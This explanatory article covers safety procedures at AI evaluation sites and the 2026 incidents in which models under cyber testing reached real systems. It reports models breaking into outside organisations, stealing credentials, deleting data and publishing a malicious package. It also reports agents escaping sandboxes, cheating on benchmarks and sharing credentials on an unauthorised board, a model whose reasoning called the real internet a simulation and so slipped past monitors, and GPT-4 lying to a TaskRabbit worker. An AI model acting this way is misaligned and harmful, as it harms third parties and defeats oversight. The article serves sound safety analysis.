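# Safety procedures at AI evaluation sites when testing goals compete with them

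## What AI evaluation sites do and what protects them

An AI evaluation site is any place where people test an AI model for dangerous abilities. It may be a developer's own research systems, a contractor's test environment or a government institute. Testers check, for example, whether a model can break into a company's network, help a novice make a biological weapon, or carry out AI research on its own. Many tests take place before a model's release because the results affect whether the developer releases it and with what protections. In 2026, several models acted against real companies and people during tests, and the safety of the test sites came into question.

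### Why developers test, and who else does

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, which may differ a good deal from what it usually does. Company safety policies base decisions on these measurements. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve developers. Nine of them set capability thresholds, levels of ability that would pose a severe risk unless the company adds protections. Nine state conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. These rules fail if the test underestimates the model, so seven of the policies also commit the company to elicitation, which means drawing out the model's full ability.

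According to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a guide from a Washington think tank, an AI model's ability becomes dangerous when it weakens something that was keeping a particular person or group from doing harm. A novice with excellent advice on growing a virus still lacks the materials and the laboratory. Computer attacks have no such physical requirements, so a model with a command line and a network connection already has most of what it needs. This is probably why nearly all the incidents of 2026 arose in cyber tests.

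Testing for these abilities ranges from cheap to very expensive. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, which describes practice among the large developers, starts with comparing a new model to an older one that the developer judged safe. If the new model consistently scores lower, further testing may be unnecessary. Otherwise, testers can check for a specific skill that experts think an attacker must have to cause serious harm, or simulate a large part of the attack and see how far the model gets.

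Developers do much of this work themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began its cyber evaluations in February 2025 with 40 exercises from a public benchmark and has since added harder ones. Developers also hire contractors such as Irregular, a security company that builds test environments and helps run them for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Irregular's *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* lists the kinds of task the company sets, from short exercises in mapping a network or evading detection to multi-stage attacks. Sharing a contractor saves each developer from building its own scenarios, but one faulty environment can then affect several companies.

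Independent research groups also evaluate AI models. METR, a non-profit, measures how well models act on their own, and Apollo Research, a London group, looks mainly for deception. Their independence is limited because they need the developers' models to do their work. METR took no payment from OpenAI for investigating one of the company's incidents, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000 (METR, 2026).

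Governments also test models, mainly through the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the institute's first year, argues that outside testers have credibility that developers lack, and that government bodies can add national security expertise. It also says the science is too new for a test to certify that a model is safe.

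### One cyber test from start to finish

Many cyber tests are capture-the-flag exercises, which human security specialists also use for training. The tester hides a piece of text, the flag, in a practice computer system, and the model must break in and retrieve it. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a scenario for such a test, in which a malicious employee at a medium-sized company wants sensitive data from its production database. The test checks whether an AI model could help. The model has to survey the company's systems, find and use private keys, extract the data and try to avoid detection.

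The test begins with a task prompt, the written instructions to the model. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the prompts in Irregular's tests of Claude set out a fictional scenario and told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. A prompt can also state the scope of a test, meaning the permitted targets and actions, but these prompts did not.

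The model then works inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment. Few details of Irregular's arrangements are public, but OpenAI's technical report on its own July incident describes a typical design. Each run had a separate virtual computer with a command line, the programming language Python, a browser and a way to install software. OpenAI set the limits on network access separately and varied them by task. Some tasks allowed no internet access, while others needed limited browsing or software downloads.

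A language model only produces text, so testers connect it to a program, called scaffolding, that carries out its commands and returns the results. The model reasons, acts, reads the results and repeats the cycle, with no person in between. The runs in which Claude models broke into real systems each lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work, according to a later assessment by Anthropic (2026).

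A transcript records everything the model writes and does, including its reasoning (the chain of thought), and the results of its actions. The score depends only on whether the model found the flag. The tester knows the flag in advance, so a program can check this without anyone reading the transcript.

That makes capture-the-flag exercises easy to score but also easy to misread. A captured flag does not show how the model got it, and models sometimes earn high scores in ways the designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. Some tests try to check for this. The public version of ExploitGym, a benchmark of software break-ins, also checks whether the model used the intended flaw. OpenAI's internal version left that check out, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

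A cyber range is a larger exercise in which the attacker works through a chain of weaknesses in a simulated network resembling a real organisation's. "The Last Ones", a range that the British and American institutes use, has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and would take a human expert around 20 hours. Testers can count completed steps as well as full solutions, which gives a finer measurement. In a joint test that CAISI (2026) published in July, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached step 17 on average and finished the range once in ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. The range has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so finishing it shows little more than that a model can attack a small, weakly defended network once it has a foothold.

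### The layers of protection

Models available to the public run with production safeguards: training to refuse harmful requests, classifiers that block dangerous activity, standing instructions from the developer, and automatic review of risky actions. Testers who want to measure a model's full ability often switch some or all of these off. Safety in such a reduced-safeguard test depends more on the protections around the model and on the people running the test.

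Some protection comes from the model's own safety training, which is part of the model at any site. Anthropic kept it in place for the tests at Irregular, although developers sometimes test "helpful-only" versions without it. Training can prevent harm that no tester foresaw, because a well-trained model may recognise a real target and stop, but it does not do so reliably. When Anthropic rebuilt one of its incidents as a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. Two newer models were willing to roughly 30% of the time, which is still far too often for a site to depend on training.

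Classifiers are separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs and can block them. Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. But a capture-the-flag exercise is an attempt to break into a computer, so a classifier that stops attacks will also interfere with the test. Once testers turn the classifier off, it can't block an attack that reaches systems outside the test.

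Containment means the barriers, chiefly the sandbox, that keep a model from reaching outside systems. A major advantage of containment is that it does not depend on the model's intentions. In October 2026, the Canadian company Cohere was testing a model from the Chinese company Alibaba when the model tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing. The attempt failed because the sandbox had no route out, according to The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026). Cohere could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate.

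In three cases, the sandbox had a route out. At Irregular the connection was open by mistake, at UK AISI the testers had opened it on purpose, and at OpenAI the models found unknown flaws in a service the company had approved for software downloads.

Scope instructions take almost no effort to write and can remove genuine ambiguity. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if its prompt had clearly explained which systems were in and out of bounds. But agents can ignore an instruction, and it covers only what its writer thought of. OpenAI (2026) reports that in UK AISI's July test, the prompt identified the permitted networks and named several forbidden systems but did not explain how the agents could and could not use the open internet.

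Real-time monitoring is automated review of a run while it happens, and it can alert a person or block an action. It can catch a model that has ignored its instructions and found a gap in the sandbox, if someone has designed the monitor to detect that behaviour. Ordinary security alarms are a poor substitute. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records out-of-scope actions (those against systems or people that the test had not authorised) between 25 and 28 July. The institute noticed them on 28 July, when a general alarm detected unusual data leaving one of its machines.

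Later review of transcripts can find incidents that everyone missed at the time, but only after the harm is done, and it can miss some too. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 runs and overlooked an incident from January 2026, which the company found only in August. Some of the automated monitors that Anthropic tested on old transcripts missed the Mythos 5 incident because they relied on the model's written reasoning, which described the real internet as a simulation.

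Detection is of little use unless somebody can act on it. Stop authority is the recognised right of a named person or system to halt a test and to decide when it may restart. How well it protects outsiders depends on the judgement of whoever holds it. UK AISI ended every run and isolated the affected machines within an hour of its alarm. At OpenAI on 27 June, responders traced suspicious network activity to a cyber evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

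### Two goals that compete

A test site has to learn as much as possible about a model while keeping the test harmless, and these goals can conflict. In July, UK AISI gave its agents open internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. This made the measurement more realistic, but it also meant that agents instructed to attack could reach real people. Anthropic says that running without the usual safeguards is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

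Safety and testing goals do not always conflict. When the American security firm Frontier Security tested Kimi K3 in a sandbox accidentally connected to the internet, the model fetched the answers from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) concludes that a high score obtained this way measures the sandbox's flaws. Tighter containment would have made that test both safer and more informative. The hard cases are those where the connection is part of what the tester wants to measure.

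### The incidents of 2026

The evidence for the incidents is uneven. Anthropic, OpenAI and UK AISI have published their own accounts of the largest ones. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta confirmed its incident to *Fortune*. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) named the model in a letter and dated the disclosure to 5 August. Irregular told Reuters, in a story carried by The News, that the cause was the same fault in its environment that Anthropic had already disclosed.

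The Kimi K3 case rests on Frontier Security's account, which UK AISI disputes, though more over who was to blame than over what the model did. eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* reports that UK AISI, whose free testing software the firm had used, called the firm's claims inaccurate and said that users are responsible for configuring the software.

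Several smaller cases come from news reports. ChinaTechNews' *When the sandbox isn't safe* (2026) mentions two from the spring, and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions a separate one at OpenAI. Kovacs' *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (2026) covers another from the autumn. The weakest source is AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), a Russian retelling of an American news story about the research company Trajectory Labs. Epoch AI, the research group targeted in that case, could not confirm which models were involved.

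| Date in 2026 | Site | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Irregular, testing for Anthropic | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems | Anthropic |
| March | Developers affiliated with Alibaba | A model connected to an outside server without permission and tried to mine cryptocurrency | ChinaTechNews |
| Early April | Anthropic | A Mythos model under test emailed a safety manager to say that it was on the internet | ChinaTechNews |
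| From April; disclosed 30 July | Irregular, testing for Anthropic | Three Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations | Anthropic |
| 8–19 July | OpenAI | Models left their sandbox and broke into OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data | OpenAI |
| Disclosed 20 July | OpenAI | A pre-release model left its sandbox and posted to GitHub; OpenAI paused it | Axios |
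| 25–28 July | UK AISI | Agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs | UK AISI |
| Disclosed 4 August | Irregular, testing for OpenAI | A model broke into a real website that shared its name with the fictional target | OpenAI |
| Disclosed 5 August | Irregular, testing for Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 broke into an unnamed organisation's systems | Office of Senator Blunt Rochester |
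| Reported 7 August | Frontier Security | Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached the internet and copied the test's answers, but attacked nobody | The Next Web |
| 20 October | Trajectory Labs | Agents, reportedly running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, probed Epoch AI's real website | AndreyEx |
| 23 October | Cohere | Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried to upload a file; the sandbox blocked it | The Vanguard USA |
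| Reported 6 November | OpenAI | An internal research model tried to get around its sandbox's network limits | Kovacs |

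## The case for testing models with safeguards removed

The case for reduced-safeguard tests rests on four premises:

1. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs an upper bound on its abilities.
2. Safeguards hide some of those abilities.
3. The test site will contain whatever the model does.
4. The information is worth the risk that remains.

The argument depends on all four premises. Someone who doubts that the site will contain the model, for instance, can accept the other three and still refuse to run the test.

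### An upper bound on ability

A developer can't easily take back a release, and people who want to misuse a model will try harder than ordinary customers to get around its safeguards. Some will use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals. Others may fine-tune the model, training it further until the refusals disappear. The Frontier Model Forum says that even attackers with few resources can do this, so a developer that tests only ordinary behaviour will underestimate what attackers could do with its model. Developers may also test more models than necessary, because missing a dangerous ability does more harm than running an extra test.

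Tests naturally produce lower bounds on a model's ability. Completing an attack shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails may lack the ability or may have had a poor prompt, weak tools or too little time.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety report released with the model in 2023, reports that outside testers found early versions of GPT-4 "ineffective" at acquiring resources and copying themselves. But the testers could not fine-tune the model and did not have the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement would require tests with fine-tuning and the final version, but released GPT-4 without those tests.

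Testers can partly correct for this by giving a model an ability that it will probably have soon. In Asterisk's *Crash Testing GPT-4*, Beth Barnes, who led those tests, describes one such intervention. The team thought it would hardly affect the conclusions because they were fairly confident that the capability would arrive soon. By the time of the interview, plug-ins provided it.

In practice, a developer gets an estimate of what a realistic attacker could achieve in the near future. The Frontier Model Forum recommends adding a margin for better techniques and treating results as valid for a limited time. It also says elicitation effort should match the effort likely attackers would make. This gives testers a basis for deciding when to stop, which the demand for an upper bound does not.

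### What safeguards hide

A model that refuses a task can get the same score as one that tries and fails. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) tested whether models could break into a target computer and start a working copy of a model there. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 6 of 43 attempts. It reached the stage of obtaining the model's files in 74% of all attempts and in 86% of the attempts it did not refuse.

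Classifiers can distort a result even more. OpenAI found that its production classifiers would have flagged the models' work on ExploitGym as unsafe, so a test with them on would have measured the classifiers rather than the models. Anthropic reports that when it and OpenAI tested each other's public models in 2025, both companies relaxed some external filters that would have interfered with the tests.

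By testing a model without safeguards, developers learn how much the safeguards have to block, and how bad things could get if someone bypassed them or stole the model. The score can overstate the danger of a release, since customers will only use the model behind classifiers and standing instructions, so developers have good reason to test the protected model as well.

The objection is stronger where safeguards hide little of what a model can do. Claude Opus 4.5 finished the whole replication task in 14% of all attempts and 16% of those it did not refuse. A tester could have left the refusals in place and excluded the refused runs. That correction fails if a model refuses the hardest tasks more often than easy ones, or if it quietly underperforms instead of refusing. Still, testers lose nothing by checking how much a safeguard distorts the result before they switch it off.

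### Protections that the measurement does not require testers to remove

Production safeguards do several jobs, though developers often speak of "reduced safeguards" as one setting. Some safeguards interfere with the ability being tested. Others could run throughout a test without affecting it, and are missing only because nobody extended them from the product to the test site.

| Protection | Effect on a cyber test | Does the measurement require its removal? |
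|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model may decline the task | Often |
| Cyber classifiers | They block the attack that the test is about | Yes |
| Production system prompt and harness | They steer the model, perhaps away from permitted attacks too | In part |
| Automatic review of risky actions | It blocks permitted attacks unless the reviewer knows the scope | Not if the reviewer knows the scope |
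| Monitoring that alerts a person | None, unless the model changes its behaviour because of it | No |
| Stop rules | They end a run after something has gone wrong | No |

OpenAI ran its July tests without its cyber classifiers or transcript monitors. It had a reason related to measurement for turning off the classifiers, but no comparable reason for leaving out the monitors, which it was already using on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents. OpenAI now requires such monitoring for every training run or evaluation in which a model at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above uses tools. It evidently thinks the tests can still measure ability with the monitors on.

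A model that knows it is being monitored may behave more cautiously than it would for an attacker. Testers can check for this by comparing scores with and without the monitor in a small, tightly sealed trial, so they don't need to leave the monitor off for every run.

The system prompt and the harness, which is a model's scaffolding, are harder to classify. The production harness comes with instructions that encourage the model to stay within bounds. After the July incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often models compromise out-of-scope infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The production harness and system prompt, which OpenAI already had, could reduce the rate to less than 1% of what it was with the lightweight prompts that the company uses for research models.

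The finding is preliminary. OpenAI attributes it to ChatGPT's harness in one place and to the harness of Codex, its coding product, in another. It says the rate "can" fall this far, which doesn't establish how far it typically falls. And because the harness and the prompt changed together, other sites can't tell from the result which change to copy.

Such a harness might spoil the measurement. An instruction to avoid harmful actions could discourage a model from attacking the practice system, and a real attacker would not include one. The 100-fold figure describes how often models attacked the wrong targets, not how many tasks they solved. A site would need to measure both before it adopted the harness.

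But the lightweight setup also spoiled the measurement. OpenAI's agents looked for the answers online instead of finding and using the software flaws in ExploitGym, and many were still attacking Hugging Face after they had already obtained the correct flag by cheating. A harness that kept them on the task would have made those scores more meaningful.

Writing a prompt for the test is probably better than copying the production prompt. The new prompt can permit any attack on the practice system and forbid everything else. Testers could then run the same tasks with the old and new prompts in a sealed sandbox and read a sample of the solutions to check whether the new prompt removes only those that came from cheating, with no loss of legitimate ones.

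In one kind of test, telling the model to stay inside the sandbox would hide what the tester wants to know, which is whether the model can escape or whether it will attack targets that nobody assigned. These tests need simulated outside systems, because a sandbox that might really fail would put other people at risk.

### Whether the site can contain the model

The case for relying on containment is reasonable because testers choose the sandbox, can inspect it before the test, and can replace dangerous parts of a task with harmless stand-ins. The Frontier Model Forum treats these precautions as part of designing a realistic test. OpenAI says it had tested and validated its sandbox before July.

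A site has to choose its barriers before it knows how capable the model is, because it runs the test to find that out. This is awkward in most fields but more serious in cyber tests, which measure the model's ability to get through barriers. A surprisingly good result in such a test can also be a containment failure.

Containment is most likely to fail when a test pushes models to maximum effort on the hardest tasks. To measure its agents' maximum ability, OpenAI let them reason for far longer in some runs than its products allow. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and join an unauthorised message board that the agents had set up. Difficult tasks had a similar effect. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these unsolved tasks made up 93% of the ones discussed on the board.

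Testers can reduce the problem by working in stages. They usually start by comparing the model with an older one, and the results can help the site choose barriers for a harder test. If a task may be impossible, the site can also leave it out until someone has shown that it can be solved. The drawback is that tasks no model has solved are also the ones that would reveal a jump in ability.

### How small risks add up over many runs

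Even with good barriers, each run has some chance of an out-of-scope action, and sites carry out a great many runs. Let *p* be the chance that one run goes out of scope. The chance that it stays in scope is 1 − *p*. If *N* runs are independent, the chance that all of them stay in scope is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one out-of-scope run is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose that *p*, the chance that any one run goes out of scope, is 1 in 100,000. Over 141,006 runs, the number in Anthropic's first review of its past tests, the chance of at least one out-of-scope run is about 76%. To keep that chance below 5%, the site would need a *p* of about 1 in 2.7 million.

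When *p* is high, the same problem arises with very few runs. In UK AISI's July test, 10 of 122 runs (8.2%) went out of scope. At that rate, a batch of ten runs has a 57% chance of including at least one out-of-scope run.

A site also can't establish that a rare failure is rare enough by waiting to see whether it happens. If a site has completed 141,006 runs without an incident, the usual 95% upper confidence limit on *p* is still about 1 in 47,000. At that rate, the next 141,006 runs would have a 95% chance of producing at least one incident.

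By the same arithmetic, a 100-fold reduction would cut the 76% in the first example to about 1.4%, and the 57% in the second to about 0.8%. These figures are only illustrative. OpenAI measured the effect on its own models and one benchmark, and the reduction elsewhere could be much smaller.

The formula assumes that runs are independent, which is often false at a test site because runs can share a fault. If one batch in ten has an accidental internet connection, and each run in a faulty batch has a 10% chance of going out of scope, the average *p* is 1%. For a batch of 100 runs, the formula gives a 63% chance of an incident. The true chance is about 10%, because nine batches in ten have no open connection. But a faulty batch will produce about ten incidents on average, which the formula doesn't show.

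Runs can also influence each other directly. On 10 July, one of OpenAI's agents found 14 working Hugging Face credentials and posted them where agents in later evaluations could find them. Runs that began after the post had a better chance of leaving their scope than earlier runs, so no single value of *p* describes both. The formula can underestimate the chance of a first incident if early runs leave useful notes before any run goes out of scope. If the sharing starts only after the first incident, its estimate of that chance may be right, but it may badly underestimate how many incidents will follow.

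For this reason, a site estimating its risk should consider what could go wrong across a whole batch as well as in a single run. It should also remove any shared service that lets runs leave each other messages, which reduces the danger and makes the simple formula more accurate.

### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, people were already arguing publicly about whether the information justifies the remaining risk. OpenAI had given early access to ARC Evals, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC) that later became METR. The team wanted to know whether GPT-4 could keep itself running without human help by making money, copying itself to new servers and avoiding shutdown.

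ARC Evals gave the model a small amount of money and connected it to a program that carried out its commands on a cloud server. Its instructions included the goal of gaining power and becoming hard to shut down. The model first wrote plans, and then researchers took it through individual tasks step by step, sometimes correcting its mistakes to see how far it was from success. The targets of the phishing task, which involved stealing login details by email, were volunteers or ARC employees playing a part.

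In one task, GPT-4 needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, and messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the answer. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the researchers had provided the TaskRabbit account and explicitly suggested hiring a worker, though many people retold the story as if hiring a human had been GPT-4's idea. ARC explained that a researcher copied each message into the chat by hand and would have taken over if the conversation had become unpleasant for the worker.

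Critics on AI safety forums thought the test itself was reckless. They asked why the testers, if they really believed the model might escape, had given it a server, money and access to people who did not know about the experiment. Some compared this to releasing a new virus in an airport to see whether it would spread. They wanted such tests run on isolated machines. One critic thought GPT-4 was harmless but worried about the precedent, since the same procedure could be disastrous with a GPT-6. Another objection was that a human overseer might not recognise a dangerous message from a much cleverer model.

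Defenders of the test pointed out that thousands of people had already used GPT-4 with less supervision, and that OpenAI was about to release it to everyone. ARC also argued that its test was much less likely to cause a catastrophe than the release, and that the larger danger was people underestimating what models could do. But it accepted the comparison with gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more dangerous to study it. ARC said that careful handling would matter more with cleverer models and with riskier methods such as fine-tuning.

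ARC Evals' *Managing risks of our own work* later described stricter rules for new experiments. Staff had to stop a run if the agent was about to interact with someone who had not consented. They approved every action during web browsing but sometimes let several routine steps run together elsewhere. The team admitted that a sufficiently capable agent might hide harmful actions from its supervisors. It thought the agents it had tested were too weak to do so, but said that "may change" as models improved.

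The document also mentions a risk that containment can't address, which is that a published description of a test can inspire people to build similar systems. The creator of Auto-GPT, an early program that let language models act on their own, said that OpenAI's description of the ARC test had inspired him. ARC Evals thought someone would soon have built such a program anyway, but it removed a good deal of detail from its next report.

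ARC had the stronger argument about GPT-4, because the model was weak, a person stood between it and the outside world, and OpenAI was going to release it anyway. None of these reasons applies easily to the tests of 2026. In the runs where Claude models broke into real systems, they worked for many hours with no person approving each step. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so there was no planned release whose risk could make the risk of the test small by comparison.

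OpenAI can still reply that information about a prototype is valuable. It expects other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon, so early knowledge gives defenders time to prepare. This is a strong argument for running some tests, but a less convincing one for running them before the site is ready, since a delay of a few weeks would probably lose only a little of that time.

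A test is also more valuable if its result could change a decision. The Frontier Model Forum notes that when a model passes every test that could have shown it lacks a skill, the developer may add precautionary safeguards instead of simulating a larger attack to see how dangerous the model is. A developer that already plans to treat its model as dangerous learns less from another risky test, though the result may still help it design the safeguards.

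OpenAI's behaviour after July suggests that it now applies a stricter standard. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company paused training for two weeks on models it planned to release. It also kept a significant number of research workloads on hold until they could meet tougher security requirements, accepting a delay in the information they would provide. Some of these workloads related to cyber abilities and to its Astra model.

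### What company policies and the EU Code require

Published company policies give elicitation more prominence than the safety of the test. Full elicitation is one of the nine common elements in METR's December 2025 comparison of these policies. Containing the model during testing is not, although a policy may partly cover it through its rules on security or on halting development.

OpenAI's policy at that time came closest to addressing the problem. It required security controls during the development of any model with "High" capability in a dangerous area. For a model with "Critical" capability, meaning it could create an entirely new kind of threat, the policy required further safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI planned to release the model. But a developer usually learns that a model has reached such a level by testing it, so that test will run under the weaker rules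 unless the developer applies the stricter ones as soon as it suspects the model has reached that level.

In the European Union, the main guidance is the Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers who sign the Code must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise the risk of underestimating a model. The methods must match the abilities of likely attackers and how people are expected to use the model. Examples include giving the model more computing time, better tools or extra training.

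In the Code's glossary, "model" generally includes the most advanced versions with few or no safeguards, so a developer can't limit its risk assessment to the product that customers see. The glossary also lists AI models among possible "insider threats", along with disgruntled employees and industrial spies.

If a model contributes to a serious cybersecurity breach, the developer must normally report it within five days of learning of the model's involvement. This duty applies throughout the model's life cycle, so it can cover a test before release. Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, and companies may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide to the Act, the European Commission was due to gain the power to enforce the rules for these models on 2 August 2026.

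## Isolation that nobody verified: the tests built by Irregular

A developer that switches off a model's safeguards for a test relies on the sandbox to protect everyone outside it. Isolation is verified when, before the run, someone has tried to reach the internet from inside the sandbox by every route open to the model and failed. Telling the model in a prompt that it has no internet access does not isolate it. Nobody has verified the isolation if the client assumes that the contractor has closed the connection and the contractor assumes that its settings are correct.

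In some cyber tests that Irregular built, developers told their models that there was no internet access, and apparently everyone involved believed this. The tests did have internet access, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into outside organisations' systems.

### What happened in Anthropic's tests

Irregular is a small company, but some of its clients are very large. Frenkel reports in *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?* that Dan Lahav, a former AI researcher, founded it in 2023, and that it has about 45 employees and has raised roughly $80 million. It typically runs thousands of simulations before a model's release, usually within 48 to 72 hours.

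Four Claude models did harm in tests built by Irregular. Anthropic says that a misconfiguration had left the machines connected to the internet and that neither company knew. The models did not have to break out of anything, and Axios corrected its article *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* to make this clear.

When Anthropic first reported the cases, it considered the Claude Opus 4.7 incident the most serious in its impact. Irregular had given a fictional target company a name that matched a real website's domain. In four runs, the model had trouble reaching the fictional target and attacked the real company instead. It took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic wrote in a later summary that the model also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, neither of which Anthropic had mentioned in July.

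Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it stayed for less than an hour. Fifteen outside systems installed it, all probably run by security firms that check new packages for malware. One of these systems leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the firm's database.

An internal research model couldn't reach its assigned target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

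The fourth case, from January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, the model disabled its own practice target, which made the exercise impossible. It tried to abandon the task, but a flaw in the test setup prevented this. It then gained administrator-level access to a third party's system, changed account settings and read one person's private information. The run ended only when its computing budget ran out. The faulty exit was a separate problem from the open connection, and a working one might have prevented the harm.

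Anthropic has since revised its view of what the models believed, but not its account of the open connection.

### How Anthropic found the incidents

OpenAI's 21 July disclosure of the Hugging Face intrusion prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing its own cyber tests two days later. Anthropic found suspicious transcripts and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had identified three incidents. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the affected organisations, except for one that it had still been unable to reach when it published its findings on 30 July.

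That first review covered 141,006 runs and found the three incidents in six of them, about one run in 23,500. It was meant to cover the runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, but Anthropic relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a batch of transcripts from tests that also had a connection. The company noticed the batch in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and found the January incident in it. The failure to verify isolation probably made this mistake easier, because it left Anthropic without a reliable list of the sandboxes that might have had internet access.

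Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026, describes a later, far wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cyber attacks. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, for signs of internet access such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed these in the second stage. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

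This is good evidence that Anthropic did not have dozens of similar cases, but weaker evidence that it had no more at all. The search method found all four known incidents, but four is a small sample. A method that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The 95% lower confidence limit on the detection rate is about 47%, and that assumes any undiscovered incidents would be as easy to recognise as the known ones.

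Other searches turned up less serious problems or none. Anthropic checked its recent internal evaluations of unreleased models and found that models had used various sandbox misconfigurations but had not compromised any system outside the sandbox. METR (2026) reported on 31 August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents attacking third parties.

### Why nobody noticed for months

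The January incident went undetected for about seven months, and the earliest of the others for about three. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the tests had finished, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. The four incidents took place in seven runs. If reviewers take a random 1% of all transcripts, they have about a 7% chance of picking at least one of those seven. With a 10% sample, the chance is about 52%, and reviewers still have to recognise what the transcript shows.

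In a faulty environment, the connection is open in every run, so a connection test can detect it even in the great majority of runs in which the model never misuses it. One test before the first run would have revealed the fault if it was already there, and repeating the test before each batch would have caught a later change. Anthropic lists careful validation of all internet access paths first among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

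The victims did not raise the alarm either. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach in July had not detected the break-ins. Irregular says the website with the unlucky name lacked several common security practices. The package registry's security systems removed the malicious package, but evidently nobody traced it back to the test.

In early April, the same month as the earliest incidents in its July report, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Anthropic's models attacked other people's systems from the machines of its contractor, Irregular, where a similar default would probably have prevented all four incidents. But the effort mainly protected Anthropic's own systems, and the company says that it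 missed evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all".

Irregular offers a different explanation: cyber test logs are very hard to monitor. They are full of attacks by design, so ordinary security tools flag permitted attacks as well as unauthorized ones. The incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns.

This account fairly describes how hard it is to tell a permitted attack from a forbidden one. But the task is much easier in a test that is supposed to have no internet access, because any successful connection to an outside website is a fault, whatever the model intended. Network logs record such connections directly. Transcripts are harder to use, since a model can mention a web address without visiting it. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Justin Elze of the security consultancy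 TrustedSec says the company should have solved this problem before it sold testing services.

### The same fault in other developers' tests

Irregular's other clients learned of their incidents after Anthropic had found its own.

| Developer | When the break-ins happened | When the developer learned of them | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January, and from April | 24 July; the January case in August | 30 July; 9 September |
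| OpenAI | Not stated | 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | Not stated | Late July | 5 August |
| Google | May | Late July | 18 September |

Irregular contacted OpenAI two days after Anthropic notified the company. OpenAI's model had also attacked a real website with the same name as the fictional target. The model exploited what seems to have been a basic weakness, then found credentials and used them to operate the site. Irregular had identified no effect beyond the site's data, but its audit was still under way. OpenAI says this incident was separate from the Hugging Face intrusion, which Frenkel's article wrongly includes among Irregular's tests.

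Meta has published less. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that its model, too, broke into a real company whose website shared the fictional target's name. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann cites a person familiar with the matter as saying the model also changed the company's internal systems. Meta promised a full retrospective once it had the facts.

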